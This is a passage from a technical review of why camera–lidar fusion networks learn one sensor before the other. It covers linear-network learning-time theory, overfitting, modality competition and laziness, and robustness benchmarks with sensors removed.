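$$\frac{t_B}{t_A} = 1 + \frac{|S_{yA}| - |S_{yB}|}{\left|\,S_{yB} - S_{yA}S_A^{-1}S_{AB}\,\right|} .$$

The numerator is A's advantage in speed, and the denominator is what remains for B to learn from.

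In this example, $y = x_A + x_B$, where $x_A$ and $x_B$ have standard deviations of 2 and 1. If the inputs are uncorrelated, $S_{yA} = 4$ and $S_{yB} = 1$, so the ratio is $1 + 3/1 = 4$. If their correlation coefficient is $\rho \ge 0$, the ratio is $1 + 3/(1-\rho^2)$. The times below are in training steps, for a learning rate of 0.04 and starting weights of size 0.001.

| Correlation $\rho$ | $S_{yA}$ | $S_{yB}$ | Left for B after A | $t_A$ | $t_B$ | Ratio |
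|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 43 | 173 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 0.75 | 35 | 173 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 0.36 | 31 | 288 | 9.3 |

In the first row, branch B's weights have grown only from 0.001 to about 0.006 by the time the network has learned A.

Engineers fit two sensors partly because their information overlaps and one can back up the other. In this theory, the same overlap delays learning of the second sensor, because the first has already accounted for what they share. At a moderate correlation, the second sensor is delayed mostly relative to the first. With a correlation of 0.5, B is learned at step 173, the same step as with no correlation, while A is learned earlier. This happens because a positive correlation also strengthens each input's relation to the target. At 0.8, B is also learned much later in absolute terms.

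If one input is a multiple of the other, B has nothing left to explain once the network has learned the first sensor, so the ratio is infinite and the network never learns B. This doesn't reduce accuracy while both sensors work, but the network has no backup if the first one fails.

In the uncorrelated case, the late-fusion network behaves like two separately trained networks. B takes four times as long as A only because it is slower to learn, and A's success does not slow it further. A plot of one branch learning before the other is therefore not enough to show that the first is suppressing the second.

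### Misattribution during the unimodal phase

While the network uses only A, it fits as much of the target as it can from A, including part of what B contributes. Zhang and colleagues call this *mis-attribution*. In the example, the correct weight on $x_A$ is 1, but the network's weight during the unimodal phase is $S_{yA}/S_A$, which is 1.25 at a correlation of 0.5 and 1.4 at 0.8. At a correlation of −0.5 it would be 0.75, which is too low. The weight moves to 1 once the network learns B.

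Something similar could happen in a vehicle if pedestrians in the training data usually appeared near pavements. A detector that had so far learned only from lidar might treat the shape of a kerb as evidence for a pedestrian, because its camera branch could not yet recognise people. If the camera branch later learned to do so, the detector could reduce the weight it gave the kerb.

The plateau can also look like the end of training. With a correlation of 0.8, A alone explains about 96 per cent of the variance of $y$, compared with 80 per cent with no correlation. The loss would therefore drop by about 96 per cent and then stay flat for some 250 steps. If training stopped there, the network would have learned nothing useful from B and would rely too heavily on A.

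### The first modality may not be the more useful one

The order of learning depends on $|S_{yA}|$ and $|S_{yB}|$, but these do not measure how much each modality contributes to the answer. Suppose that $y = 0.4x_A + x_B$, with the same standard deviations of 2 and 1 and no correlation between the inputs. Then

$$S_{yA} = 0.4\times 4 = 1.6, \qquad S_{yB} = 1\times 1 = 1 ,$$

so the network learns A first. The variance that A explains is $0.4^2\times 4 = 0.64$, while B explains 1. Learning B first would have reduced the loss more. Zhang and colleagues call this *superficial modality preference*.

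In *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization*, Fernando, Xiao and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in a toy network. The modality the network learned first lowered the loss by less than the one it learned later.

Joint training learns one sensor first because the inputs differ in scale. An input that varies more produces larger gradients for the same weight, so the network learns it sooner even if the target depends on it only weakly. Changing only the units of sensor A, so that $x_A$ halves and its coefficient doubles to 0.8, leaves its contribution at 0.64 but lowers $S_{yA}$ to 0.8, and the network now learns B first.

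If the components of each modality are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the preference cannot be superficial, because the variance explained by modality A or B is then exactly $|S_{yA}|^2$ or $|S_{yB}|^2$. Rescaling each pixel or lidar coordinate separately does not guarantee uncorrelated components, since neighbouring pixels remain strongly correlated.

### The layer at which the branches meet

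Adding layers to a late-fusion linear network slows the learning of both modalities by the same factor, so the time ratio does not change. Moving the fusion layer changes the ratio because the branches share the layers after the fusion point. With intermediate fusion, learning A also increases the weights of these shared layers, so branch B gets larger gradients than it would if it had to build up all its layers alone. The unimodal phase therefore gets shorter as the branches share more layers.

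Zhang and colleagues tested this on a nonlinear task. The network received two images of the same handwritten digit and had to name it. The second image was noisy in 60 per cent of examples, the first in 20 per cent, and neither in the remaining 20 per cent. The more reliable image varied between examples, as the more reliable sensor does in driving. They measured how long the network trained before it first reached 50 per cent accuracy from each image, with the other replaced by a blank, and divided the longer time by the shorter. The table gives averages over five runs.

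| Layer at which the images combine | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 1.53 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 3.38 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 6.38 | 2.53 |

The fully connected network took over six times as long to learn from the less reliable image when fusion came at its last layer. The trend was weaker in the convolutional network, which is more similar to a camera branch, and there was almost no delay until fusion came at the fourth layer. These networks started with a standard software library's ordinary random weights, so the effect does not require unusually small starting weights. But the times come from tests in which one image was blank, and such tests may understate what a network has learned from the other image.

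Early fusion also has a disadvantage. In another task, the target was $y = x_A + \mathrm{XOR}(x_B)$, where $x_A$ is a number, $x_B$ is a pair of values that are each 1 or −1, and XOR (*exclusive or*) depends on whether the two values differ. Neither value in the pair is informative alone, so the network has to build features that combine them. Two-layer late-fusion networks with ReLU, a standard nonlinearity that sets negative values to zero, always built such features.

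Early-fusion networks trained poorly and sometimes failed altogether. Their first-layer weights moved towards the direction most correlated with the target, which was mainly $x_A$, and this effect grew with the variance of $x_A$. At a standard deviation of 3, the network could keep using $x_A$ and never learn the XOR part. Separate branches kept the easy input from interfering with the learning of harder features.

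Zhang and colleagues suggest that the choice of fusion layer is a trade-off. Early fusion lets modalities help each other, while late fusion gives each branch room to learn its own features. A camera branch has many such features to learn, from edges and textures up to whole objects, so it is not clear that moving a driving network's fusion point to the first layer would fix the imbalance.

### The greedy learner hypothesis

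Wu and colleagues had already proposed the *greedy learner hypothesis*, that a network comes to depend on the modality it can learn from fastest and does not go on to learn the others. This last claim is stronger than the linear theory, in which the network eventually learns the second modality unless it is wholly redundant. With limited training data, however, the network can neglect the second modality permanently.

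Their networks also differ from Zhang and colleagues' in how the branches interact. Training minimises the sum of two losses, one for each branch's output. In the gesture network, gradient descent can reduce the error at the colour output by improving either the colour branch or the links that bring in information from the depth branch. If depth is quicker to learn from, the links reduce the error first, leaving less error to drive improvement in the colour branch. These two routes to the same output compete even though the network has no single shared loss.

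To compare these routes, Wu and colleagues defined the *conditional learning speed*. For any group of parameters $\theta$, they divide the squared size of the gradient $G_i$ at step $i$ by the squared size of the parameters:

$$\mu(\theta; i) = \frac{\|G_i\|^2}{\|\theta_i\|^2} .$$

Dividing by the size of the parameters makes sense in networks with normalisation layers, where mainly the direction of the weights matters. Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters of branch 0, and $\theta_0'$ the parameters of the fusion layers that carry information from modality 1 to branch 0's output. Write $U_t(\theta)$ for the total of $\mu$ over the first $t$ steps. The speed of modality 1, given modality 0, is then

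$$s_t(m_1 \mid m_0) = \log U_t(\theta_0') - \log U_t(\theta_0) .$$

A positive value means that branch 0's output has been learning more through the links than through its own branch. Swapping the roles of the modalities gives the other speed, and the difference between the two speeds indicates which modality is ahead. Unlike the conditional utilization rate, the speeds can be computed during training without test data.

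Wu and colleagues trained 80 networks on coloured and grey digits, 27 on front and rear views of 3D objects, and 60 on gestures, varying the learning rate and random starting weights. The average difference in utilization rates was about 0.3 for the digits, 0.1 for the object views and 0.4 for the gestures. The object views were also nearly equal in single-modality accuracy, at 89 and 88 per cent. Across the networks, the differences in learning speed were distributed much like the differences in utilization.

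That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because both quantities come from the same joint training runs, and the finished network is likely to use a route that has received large updates. A more independent test would measure how fast each modality learns alone and use those speeds to predict which one dominates in joint training. Vo and colleagues raise a related objection, that the dominant modality distorts indicators based on joint gradients.

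Intervening in training gives more convincing evidence. When Wu and colleagues sped up learning from the slower modality, the average imbalance fell from about 0.4 to 0.3 on gestures and from about 0.1 to nearly zero on object views. This suggests that learning speed helps cause the imbalance, although most of the gesture imbalance remained.

They also found that penalizing large parameters made the imbalance worse. On the object views, the imbalance rose markedly once the weight of the penalty reached $10^{-5}$. A plausible reason is that the penalty discourages the network from learning a second set of features once the first is good enough.

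The hypothesis strictly concerns networks trained on a sum of branch losses. *MILES* (2025) notes that the same behaviour appears in networks trained on a single joint loss, which is more common in camera–lidar detectors.

### The role of chance

In Wu and colleagues' control experiment, networks with two identical inputs still came to prefer one copy, which a difference in learning speed between the inputs cannot explain. In the smallest late-fusion example, identical inputs make both branches grow at the same relative rate, so their weights keep their initial ratio. If each of branch A's two weights starts twice as large as branch B's, A ends up supplying four fifths of the output, because each branch contributes the product of its two weights.

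*A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) describes this as a race between pathways to explain the variation in the data. If the starting weights are unequal, one pathway can explain all the variation while the other stays inactive, which would account for why the network relies more on one copy.

Chance plays a larger part, even when the modalities differ, in an earlier proof by Huang and colleagues (2022), as Zhang and colleagues summarise it. The proof shows that two-layer late-fusion networks favour the modalities that happen to correlate better with the random starting weights of their encoders. Zhang and colleagues assume that both branches start at about the same size, so their formula depends on the data instead. Wu and colleagues' results are consistent with both chance and the data playing a part, since the preference between distinct modalities was systematic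 only on average.

Training the branches separately first also changes the outcome. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) paired sound and image branches, each taken from five stages of separate training, to give 25 starting points for joint training. Some of these gave sound a large lead before joint training began. The information available only from the two modalities together rose at first with separate training, then fell if a branch trained alone for too long.

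### From linear networks to driving networks

Several parts of the linear theory hold in less artificial settings. Zhang and colleagues found the same time ratios with logistic loss, a common choice for classification, because it behaves almost like squared error while the outputs are small. Two-layer ReLU networks also followed the formula closely when the target was linear, although they took about twice as long to learn. In the digit experiment, only the effect of fusion depth carried over, and it did so as a trend rather than a numerical prediction.

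Later theory shows that learning in steps can occur in more kinds of networks, though it does not deal specifically with modalities. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) explains it in the same way for ReLU, convolutional and attention networks. In this account, training moves from one saddle point to the next, and each move brings one or a few more units (neurons, convolutional filters or attention heads) into use.

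In linear networks, the delay comes from unequal correlations in the data. In a simplified form of attention, it comes largely from unequal starting values, because a unit grows faster as it gets larger. For example, if a weight $v$ grows at the rate $v^2$, a weight that starts at 0.002 reaches 1 by the time one that starts at 0.001 has reached only about 0.002. This suggests that random starting weights may matter more in detectors that fuse sensors with attention, though nobody in this line of work has tested that on driving data.

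The same paper describes the theory's limits. Larger random starting weights shorten the plateaus, and networks that start with large weights generally do not learn in distinct steps. Networks with the smooth *tanh* nonlinearity probably do not either. The detailed analysis covers two-layer networks, and for deeper ones the paper relies on simulations and conjecture. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) analyses deep ReLU networks with small starting weights, but only their escape from the first saddle, near zero.

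Learning from one source before the other can help. *Computational Thresholds in Multi-Modal Learning via the Spiked Matrix-Tensor Model* (2025) studies two correlated sources of data, one much harder to learn from than the other. Estimating the easy signal first and starting from that estimate made the hard signal recoverable in conditions where fitting both at once failed. Correlation between the sources helped because the first estimate directly guided the learning of the second source. In the linear late-fusion network, correlation causes delay because branch A passes only a smaller error to branch B.

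The usual explanation for the imbalance between cameras and lidar is that the lidar branch learns faster because lidar measures geometry directly. *SiMO* (2026), which describes a detector designed to work with either sensor alone, proposes this as a primary cause. It argues that a network can extract positions far more directly from a point cloud than from flat images, so the lidar branch improves first and comes to dominate joint training. It calls the resulting competition "largely inevitable" in ordinary end-to-end training.

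This is plausible, but the linear theory does not establish it. The formula relies on correlations between the raw inputs and the target, which are zero for $x_B$ in the XOR task. It therefore predicts that the network never learns $x_B$, yet the late-fusion ReLU networks learned it every time. A car's presence is also far from a weighted sum of pixel values, so raw correlations are a poor guide to how fast a camera branch learns. Many driving detectors also start with an image network pretrained on other images, which violates the assumption of small random weights and means the camera branch begins partly trained. We would need to measure the detectors themselves to find out whether they still learn lidar faster, and by how much.

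## Why the second sensor may stay badly learned

When engineers stop training a fusion network, one branch is often still poor. In the linear theory, a branch that starts learning late eventually catches up unless its input is wholly redundant, but in practice engineers have limited data and training time. Researchers disagree about why the branch stays poor. Some blame overfitting, some the random starting weights, and others a training error that reaches zero too early or noise that the fusion layers cannot separate from useful features.

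### When an extra input lowers accuracy

In *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) trained networks to recognise 400 kinds of human action in Kinetics, a set of about 260,000 video clips. The inputs were colour frames, sound and optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves between frames. The table compares each late-fusion network with the best network trained on just one of its inputs.

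| Inputs trained jointly | Joint accuracy, per cent | Best single input, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and colour | 71.4 | 72.6 (colour) |
| Colour and flow | 71.3 | 72.6 (colour) |
| Sound and flow | 58.3 | 62.1 (flow) |
| All three | 70.0 | 72.6 (colour) |

Adding inputs lowered accuracy in all four cases, although a joint network could match the single-input one by giving the other inputs zero weight. Gradient descent did not find that solution. The joint networks scored lower on new clips but almost always higher on the training clips, which is the usual sign of *overfitting*, or learning patterns that hold only in the training examples.

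Wang and colleagues give two causes. A network for sound and colour has nearly twice the parameters of one for colour alone, and the modalities overfit at different rates. Trained separately, the sound network overfitted the most and the colour network the least, so no single stopping point suits both. Stopping early tended to leave the colour branch undertrained. Two other standard measures, randomly switching off units during training and fusing the branches at a middle layer, each raised the joint network's accuracy by about 1.5 points, leaving it only 0.3 and 0.2 points above colour alone, respectively.

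To compare the rates, they define an *overfitting-to-generalization ratio*. Over any stretch of training, let $G$ be the fall in the loss on held-out data, and let $O$ be the growth of the gap between the held-out loss and the training loss. The ratio is

$$\mathrm{OGR} = |O/G| .$$

If the training loss falls from 2.0 to 1.5 while the held-out loss falls from 2.2 to 2.0, the gap grows by 0.3 and the held-out loss improves by 0.2, so the ratio of gap growth to improvement is 1.5. Most of what the network learned in that stretch does not carry over to new data. Gradient-Blending uses this ratio to weight the losses of the branches.

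The finding does not always hold, since the joint gesture networks described earlier and the joint network on AVE both beat the best single-modality network in each case. Overfitting at different rates explains how joint training can waste a good input even when the network has ample capacity for it, but it does not determine which modality the finished network will rely on.

### Stopping too early or too late

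The linear theory shows how overfitting can make a temporary delay permanent. Zhang and colleagues trained two-layer linear networks on either 700 or 70 examples. The networks took two inputs of 50 numbers each, which makes 100 effective parameters. With 700 examples, both early and late fusion ended with a lower error on new data than a single-modality network could reach.

With 70 examples, the early-fusion network learned both inputs in one short transition. Its error on new data fell during the transition and rose afterwards, so stopping training when that error was lowest gave a network that used both inputs and had not overfitted much.

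The late-fusion network had no stopping point at which it had learned both modalities without overfitting. It learned the faster modality first, and then its training loss plateaued while its error on new data rose, because it was fitting noise in that modality. The error was lowest just after the network had learned the first modality, so stopping there left the second unlearned. Training until the network had learned both overfitted the first, and the final error could be worse than that of a single-modality network.

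Ordinary practice favours stopping early. Wu and colleagues, for example, trained each network until it classified every training example correctly, but then kept the version with the highest validation accuracy. If that version comes from the plateau, the selection step discards whatever the second branch learned later. More data would remove the dilemma in the linear case. It is hard to say whether a driving detector has enough data to avoid it, because the number of parameters is a poor guide to how easily a nonlinear network overfits.

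Longer training may not fix a badly learned second sensor, even when overfitting is not a problem. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, found that interfering with the first stage of training can permanently impair what a network learns from several sources. The effect appeared in deep linear networks but not in shallow ones, so the two-layer theory may be too optimistic about late recovery. However, they studied disturbances and sensory deficits, so their results don't establish whether a fast-learning lidar branch does the same damage to a camera branch as blurred camera images would.

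### Modality competition

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, proved that one modality can stay unlearned even when data is plentiful. Their proof concerns classification into $K$ classes from two modalities, $r = 1, 2$, generated by a *sparse coding* model:

$$X^r = M^r z^r + \xi^r .$$

The columns of $M^r$ are orthogonal, and each is a feature that belongs to one class. The sparse vector $z^r$ gives the strength of each feature in the example, and $\xi^r$ is noise. Usually the feature of the correct class is strong, and the modality is *sufficient*. With a small probability $\mu_r$, that feature is weaker than the features of other classes, and the modality is *insufficient* for that example. For an unlit car at night, the camera image might be insufficient while the lidar scan is sufficient.

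The network is a late-fusion design with $m$ units for each class in each branch. Its score for class $j$ is

$$f_j(X) = \sum_{l=1}^{m} \Big[\sigma\big(\langle w_{j,l,1}, X^1\rangle\big) + \sigma\big(\langle w_{j,l,2}, X^2\rangle\big)\Big] .$$

The function $\sigma$ is a smoothed ReLU. It is zero for negative inputs, grows like $x^q$ (with $q \geq 3$) for small positive inputs, and is linear beyond a threshold.

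Let $\Gamma_{j,r}$ be the best match between the feature of class $j$ in modality $r$ and any of the $m$ units for that class. It starts at a small random value. While it is small, each training step changes it by roughly

$$\Delta \Gamma_{j,r} \approx \eta\, d_{j,r}\, \Gamma_{j,r}^{\,q-1},$$

where $d_{j,r}$ measures the strength of the feature in the training data. A better match therefore improves faster. Solving this equation gives a take-off time proportional to $1/(d_{j,r}\Gamma_{j,r}^{q-2})$, with $\Gamma_{j,r}$ at its starting value, so the modality that takes off first is the one with the larger

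$$\Gamma_{j,r}^{(0)}\, d_{j,r}^{\,1/(q-2)} .$$

Huang and colleagues prove that, for nearly every class, one modality leads on this measure by enough that its match grows to full size while the other's is still near its starting value. The second modality's match then stays there until the training loss has nearly converged, because the first modality already gives the right answer on the training examples. This happens separately for each class, so a network could learn cars from lidar and traffic cones from the camera.

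According to the main theorem, the trained network has zero training error, but with probability $p_2$ the branch for modality 1 has a test error of at least $1/K$ when used alone, and with probability $p_1$ the same holds for modality 2. The two probabilities add up to almost 1, and neither is negligible even if one modality has much stronger features. The bound is modest, although Huang and colleagues call an error of $1/K$ almost random guessing. With 100 classes, it is an error rate of 1 per cent, whereas guessing would be wrong 99 per cent of the time. A branch that failed completely on a single class would reach the bound.

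One corollary is that the joint network's error is about $p_1\mu_1 + p_2\mu_2$, a weighted average of the two single-modality errors. If modality 1 is insufficient in 1 per cent of examples, modality 2 is insufficient in 3 per cent, and $p_1 = 0.9$, the joint network's error is about 1.2 per cent, slightly worse than modality 1 alone. A network that had learned both modalities could be right whenever at least one of them was sufficient. The corollary implies that joint training never beats the better modality alone, which is too pessimistic for the gesture and AVE networks.

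The proof assumes that each branch has one trained layer and that a fixed output layer adds up the units. It also assumes small random starting weights, many classes, and a large training set with few insufficient examples. A driving detector, by contrast, has deep branches, a trained fusion layer and, on nuScenes, ten classes.

To check their theorem, Huang and colleagues trained Transformers to classify products from a photograph and a title, using about 600,000 training examples. The better single-modality network beat the joint one. When probed, both jointly trained branches did worse than their separately trained counterparts, and the image branch's accuracy dropped to zero for some classes, such as "fabric" and "business". This is consistent with the modalities competing separately for each class. But the experiment compares only finished branches, so it does not test the theorem's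 distinctive claim, which links the outcome to the starting weights.

### Modality laziness

In *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning*, Du, Teng and colleagues (2023) ran the same kind of branch test on two public video datasets, VGG-Sound (309 classes of sound event) and UCF101 (101 classes of human action). The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of a new linear classifier on each frozen branch.

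| Branch | Trained alone | Joint, linear fusion layer | Joint, attention fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Sound, colour | 23.2 | 15.6 | 13.3 |
| VGG-Sound, sound | 45.2 | 43.4 | 44.0 |
| UCF101, colour | 77.1 | 75.7 | 74.8 |
| UCF101, optical flow | 75.0 | 48.1 | 7.7 |

Every jointly trained branch did worse than its separately trained counterpart, but one branch in each pair lost far more than the other. On UCF101, optical flow lost 27 points with the linear fusion layer while colour lost 1.4, even though the two inputs were almost equally informative when used alone. A small advantage for one input can therefore leave the other much less well learned, which fits a race between the branches better than a reasonable weighting toward the more informative input.

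Du and colleagues call this *modality laziness*. They explain it by assuming that a network learns features in order, starting with those that most often predict the answer, and stops once it makes no errors on the training examples. The network never learns the remaining features, even if they would help on new data.

Suppose there are 100 training examples, the features occur independently, and a feature is never wrong when present. The strongest lidar features cover 90, 70, 60 and 60 per cent of examples, and the strongest camera features cover 80, 60, 60, 60 and 60 per cent. A lidar network needs all four of its features to leave less than one example uncovered, and a camera network needs all five. A joint network needs only three: the 90 and 70 per cent features from lidar and the 80 per cent one from the camera. These leave $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$ examples uncovered.

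Both branches are now worse than if they had been trained alone. The joint network has no evidence for 0.6 per cent of new examples, compared with about 0.0025 per cent for the two separate networks, which would have nine features between them. Du and colleagues prove more generally that joint training learns no more features in total than the modality that needs fewer would learn alone. Their proof assumes the order of learning instead of deriving it from gradient descent. It also allows for *paired features*, which a network can learn only from the two modalities together and which are the reason to train jointly.

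This account and the overfitting account disagree about what is wrong with the weak branch. If the branch had overfitted, it should have performed well earlier in training and then got worse. Du and colleagues tested the colour branch on VGG-Sound and the flow branch on UCF101 throughout training, and found both far behind their separately trained counterparts all along, so these branches had learned too little at every stage. The results also fit poorly with the simplest version of the laziness account, because zero training error can hold a branch back only once the network reaches it. The gradual shrinking of the shared error would explain the early gap better.

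Another of their experiments shows that a fusion network can use a well-trained branch poorly. They froze two separately trained UCF101 branches, trained only a linear layer on top of both, and then tested the part of the layer that belonged to each input. The flow part reached 52.9 per cent, compared with 75.0 for the original flow network, and the colour part reached 68.2, compared with 77.1. The features were all available from the start, so the branches' starting weights and learning speeds cannot explain these drops, and the shared error was enough to leave a single layer badly trained.

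### Noise in shared units

In *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse*, Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to the fusion layers rather than to a shortage of error to learn from. Many units in these layers are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to more than one feature. If one unit responds both to a lidar feature that marks a car and to glare in the camera image, the network cannot suppress the glare without also losing the lidar feature. The glare then masks the useful evidence in the image, and the camera stops helping to reduce the training loss.

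The features share units because gradient descent tends to change a layer along only a few independent directions, fewer than the features would need to be kept apart. For $k$ modalities whose branches produce $D_1, \dots, D_k$ features, the smallest number being $D_{\min}$, Chaudhuri and colleagues put the probability that a unit mixes modalities at no less than

$$k(k-1)\,\frac{D_{\min}^2}{(D_1+\dots+D_k)^2} .$$

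They describe this as quadratic growth in the number of modalities, $k$. But if all branches are the same width, the expression reduces to $1 - 1/k$, which is 1/2 for two modalities, 2/3 for three, and always below 1. The problem should therefore already be substantial with two sensors. Their main theorems also assume that every feature carries the same amount of unique information about the answer, which is unlikely to hold for a camera and a lidar.

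Their evidence comes mainly from predicting death or readmission in MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. They increased the weight on the neglected modality to force the network to use it, and measured the *rank* of the fused representation, which is the number of independent directions it occupies. The rank fell sharply at a weight of about 4, to below that of a network trained on the neglected modality alone. It did not fall this way when they first trained the neglected branch to imitate the dominant one.

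This suggests that simply increasing a neglected sensor's contribution can fail, because doing so also amplifies its noise. The success of the pretrained branch is weaker support for the theory, because such a branch also starts with better features and should therefore improve results even if the laziness account is correct.

The stronger modality can also suffer. Kenneth, Khosmood and Edalat (2026), in *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion*, classified styles of humour from text, sound and video, with text by far the most informative. In one network, where each modality drew on the others through attention, the accuracy of the text pathway dropped from 74.9 to 56.4 per cent. They attribute this partly to the architecture, which mixes weak signals into the strong one regardless of how fast each modality learns. The 18.5-point drop probably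 overstates the damage, because a pathway that has learned to work with others may do badly when tested by itself.

### Would another run favour the same sensor?

If the random starting weights determine which sensor the network relies on, training again from new starting weights should sometimes change which sensor that is. If it depends instead on how quickly the network learns from each sensor, the network should rely on the same sensor in every run, as long as the data and architecture stay the same.

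| Account | Which modality comes out ahead | Effect of new starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear theory (Zhang and colleagues) | The one more strongly correlated with the answer | Almost none |
| Overfitting (Wang and colleagues) | Not specified | Not specified |
| Competition (Huang and colleagues) | For each class, the one with the better mix of starting match and signal strength | Can reverse the result, mostly where signals are similar |
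| Laziness (Du and colleagues) | The one with the most predictive features | None, by assumption |
| Collapse (Chaudhuri and colleagues) | The one whose useful features are less masked by noise | Not specified |

The linear theory and the competition theorem disagree because branches grow differently in the networks they analyze. In the two-layer linear network, the time to learn a modality depends on the logarithm of its starting weights. Doubling them from 0.001 to 0.002 shortens the time by only 10 per cent, so a modest advantage in the data outweighs it. In Huang and colleagues' smoothed-ReLU network with $q = 3$, doubling the starting match halves the time, so luck in the starting weights matters much more. Real networks could lie anywhere between the two.

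Wu and colleagues still provide the best evidence from repeated runs. Their networks relied more on one of two identical inputs at random, but when the inputs differed, they relied more on a particular one on average. This difference was large for gestures and slight for the two views of an object, as expected if chance determines which input a network relies on when the two are similar. But the runs also differed in learning rate, so the starting weights don't account for all the variation between them.

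Zhang and colleagues' results on noisy digits suggest that the data, more than the random start, determines which sensor a network learns first. With fusion at the last layer, the time ratio averaged 6.38 over the five random starts, with a standard deviation of only 1.12. Five runs of one task cannot rule out that the order occasionally reverses in other settings.

Lidar's regular dominance rules out a random outcome with equal odds for each sensor, but the outcome could still be random with odds that favour lidar. Suppose $q = 3$, each branch has ten units per class, and the random starting weights are equally spread in both branches. If the lidar signal $d$ is three times as strong as the camera's, the camera wins a given class only when its best starting match is more than three times as good as lidar's, which happens about 4 per cent of the time. With ten independent classes, lidar would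 win all ten in about two runs out of three. Since $d$ depends on the cube of a feature's strength when $q = 3$, lidar features would need to be only 44 per cent stronger to make $d$ three times as large.

Pretraining the camera network makes the starting weights a less likely explanation for lidar's advantage. An image network that has already learned to recognise objects should start with weights that suit many camera features, which should favour the camera. This may not help much with distance, since pretraining on ordinary photographs does not teach it directly. But if lidar still comes out ahead, the more likely reason is that its features are easier to learn or more predictive of where objects are.

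Learning speed and laziness remain the best explanations, and both could be true, since learning speed concerns which branch gets ahead and laziness concerns why the other then stops improving. The collapse account also fits, because camera features smeared over several metres of road are the kind of noise that could contaminate a shared fusion layer. One could separate these explanations by training the same detector from many random starts and probing both branches for every object class. If the stronger branch for some classes changed between runs, that would suggest the starting weights were responsible. If the lidar branch were stronger in every run, the next step would be to slow its learning. If the camera branch then improved but the detector's accuracy did not, the fault would probably lie in the fusion layers.

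## Evidence from camera–lidar driving networks

Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, removed all lidar points from two driving datasets, nuScenes and Waymo, and left the camera images intact. The three leading camera–lidar detectors they tested, PointAugmenting, MVX-Net and TransFusion, all scored 0 mAP, while a camera-only detector scored 34.9 on nuScenes. The detectors' design made this result inevitable, so it is weak evidence about the effects of training. Liang, Xie and colleagues (2022) explain that such detectors used lidar points, or objects proposed from them, to look up image features, so they could not retrieve those features without lidar. Liang and colleagues built a detector, BEVFusion, whose camera branch needs no lidar input. Liu, Tang and colleagues used the same name that year for their own detector, which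 also has an independent camera branch.

### Later detectors with a sensor missing

An independent camera branch was not enough. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*, compared detectors on nuScenes with either all lidar points removed or all six camera images set to zero. The table gives mAP.

| Detector | Both sensors | No lidar | No cameras |
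|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 0.0 | 61.6 |
| BEVFusion (Liang) | 67.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| BEVFusion (Liu) | 68.5 | 0.2 | 58.8 |
| DeepInteraction | 69.9 | 0.0 | 53.9 |
| UniTR | 70.5 | 0.1 | 60.4 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 35.0 | 58.2 |
| MetaBEV | 68.0 | 39.0 | 63.6 |
| CMT | 70.3 | 38.3 | 61.7 |

Neither version of BEVFusion detects many objects without lidar, although its design doesn't prevent the camera branch from working. The three detectors that still score 35 or more without lidar come from groups that set out to handle missing sensors. To that end, MetaBEV and CMT were trained partly on examples with a sensor randomly removed.

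Scores without lidar depend on the test. In *LiteFusion*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2025) report 14.2 mAP for Liang and colleagues' BEVFusion and 11.6 for TransFusion without lidar, while Park and colleagues report zero for both. The two groups may have replaced the missing lidar features differently. Ren and colleagues replaced them with zeros.

Losing the cameras also lowers the score more than it should. *Fusion4CA* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 64.7 for the lidar-only version of Liu and colleagues' BEVFusion, which is 5.9 points more than the fused version scores with black images. The fused network therefore does respond to its cameras, and part of the drop may come from treating a black image as a real one.

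Training with missing sensors reduces the asymmetry but does not remove it. *MambaFusion* (2026) describes a detector trained with sensors dropped at a probability of 0.15. The detector keeps 85.2 per cent of its mAP without cameras and 67.3 per cent without lidar. Some asymmetry is reasonable, because lidar alone is much better at 3D detection than cameras alone.

A fused detector with degraded lidar can perform worse than a camera-only detector. In *Towards a Robust Sensor Fusion Step for 3D Object Detection*, Kårefjärds, Wozniak and colleagues (2023) reduced the nuScenes lidar from 32 beams to one. Liang and colleagues' BEVFusion fell from 54.0 to 15.2 mAP and TransFusion from 59.0 to 2.2, while a camera-only detector scored 29.8. The cameras helped the fused networks a little, since a lidar-only detector fell to 0.6, but both networks used the intact images less effectively than the camera-only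 detector did.

None of these tests can distinguish a badly trained camera branch from a good one whose features the rest of the network cannot use without lidar features.

### The camera branch before and after joint training

The branch probe in UBD-Bench can tell them apart, because it scores each branch with a new output module. Liu and colleagues applied it to ten models across four tasks, counting BEVFusion twice because it appears in two of them. Besides 3D detection, the tasks are:

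- drawing road features such as lane dividers as lines;
- assigning six map categories to the squares of a BEV grid;
- predicting which cells of a three-dimensional grid contain something, and what it is.

They score the grid tasks by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their union. Mean IoU averages this over classes.

| Task and model | Measure | Camera branch trained alone | After joint training | Share lost |
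|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: BEVFusion | mAP | 33.47 | 11.58 | 65% |
| Detection: CMT | mAP | 36.43 | 10.50 | 71% |
| Map lines: MapTR | mAP | 51.09 | 40.42 | 21% |
| Map lines: HIMap | mAP | 64.41 | 57.17 | 11% |
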